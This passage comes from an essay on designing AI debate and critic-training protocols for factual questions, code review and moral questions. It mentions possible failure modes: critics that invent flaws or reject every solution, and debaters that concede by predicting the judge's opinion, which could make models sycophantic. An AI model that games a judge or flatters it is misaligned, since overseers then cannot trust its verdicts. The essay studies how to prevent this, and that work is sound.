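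### A factual question with two answers

Suppose two debaters argue about what happened in a story the judge hasn't read, and a debater gets a bonus for withdrawing a false answer. The protocol should assign the sides so that the bonus doesn't affect which answer a debater picks. Debaters should be free to concede individual points, but should give up their answer only when a quotation or test settles the question. Developers can check a sample of those concessions and give both sides a log of every passage either has opened.

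The judge doesn't need an undecided verdict here, because a probability near 50% means the same thing. Several judges may be better than one. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, weighted voting among human judges raised accuracy from 46% before the debate to 65% afterward, though none of the group methods significantly helped AI judges.

### A review that may find no fault

A code reviewer should be able to approve good code. The critic's reward should therefore depend on whether its assessment was right, as far as later tests can show, and not just on whether the judge rejected the code. If the critic finds no error, it can direct the judge to the part that most deserves checking, as one of Kenton and colleagues' prompts suggests, instead of vouching for the code or inventing a flaw. For the function, it could write, "I found no failing input, but look at the starting value."

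The critic should have the burden of proof, and the author of the code should be able to reply. Developers also have to decide which mistake is worse. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong solution teaches a model that flawed reasoning is fine, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. This difference favors a demanding critic, as long as the critic doesn't learn to reject every solution. When an objection remains unresolved, the developer can run more tests or ask a person instead of making the judge guess.

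### A contested moral question

No later check can settle a question like whether a teacher should overlook a struggling student's cheating, so developers can't reward debaters for conceding correctly or measure whether the truthful side gets more reward. If the judge's verdict is the only reward, conceding at the right time means predicting the judge's opinion. Carro and colleagues warn that poor training signals on subjective questions could make models more sycophantic.

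Debaters should therefore keep their assigned sides, tell the judge that the protocol assigned those sides, and not see the judge's views. They should still concede facts, such as what the school's rules say, and developers can penalize false claims about such facts. The judge should be free to leave the moral question open. The adjudicator in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* works from a stated ethical system with a set weight, which at least makes its assumptions visible. Running it with several ethical systems would show which conclusions depend on the choice of system. For those conclusions, giving people the debate to read seems better than training a model on the verdict.
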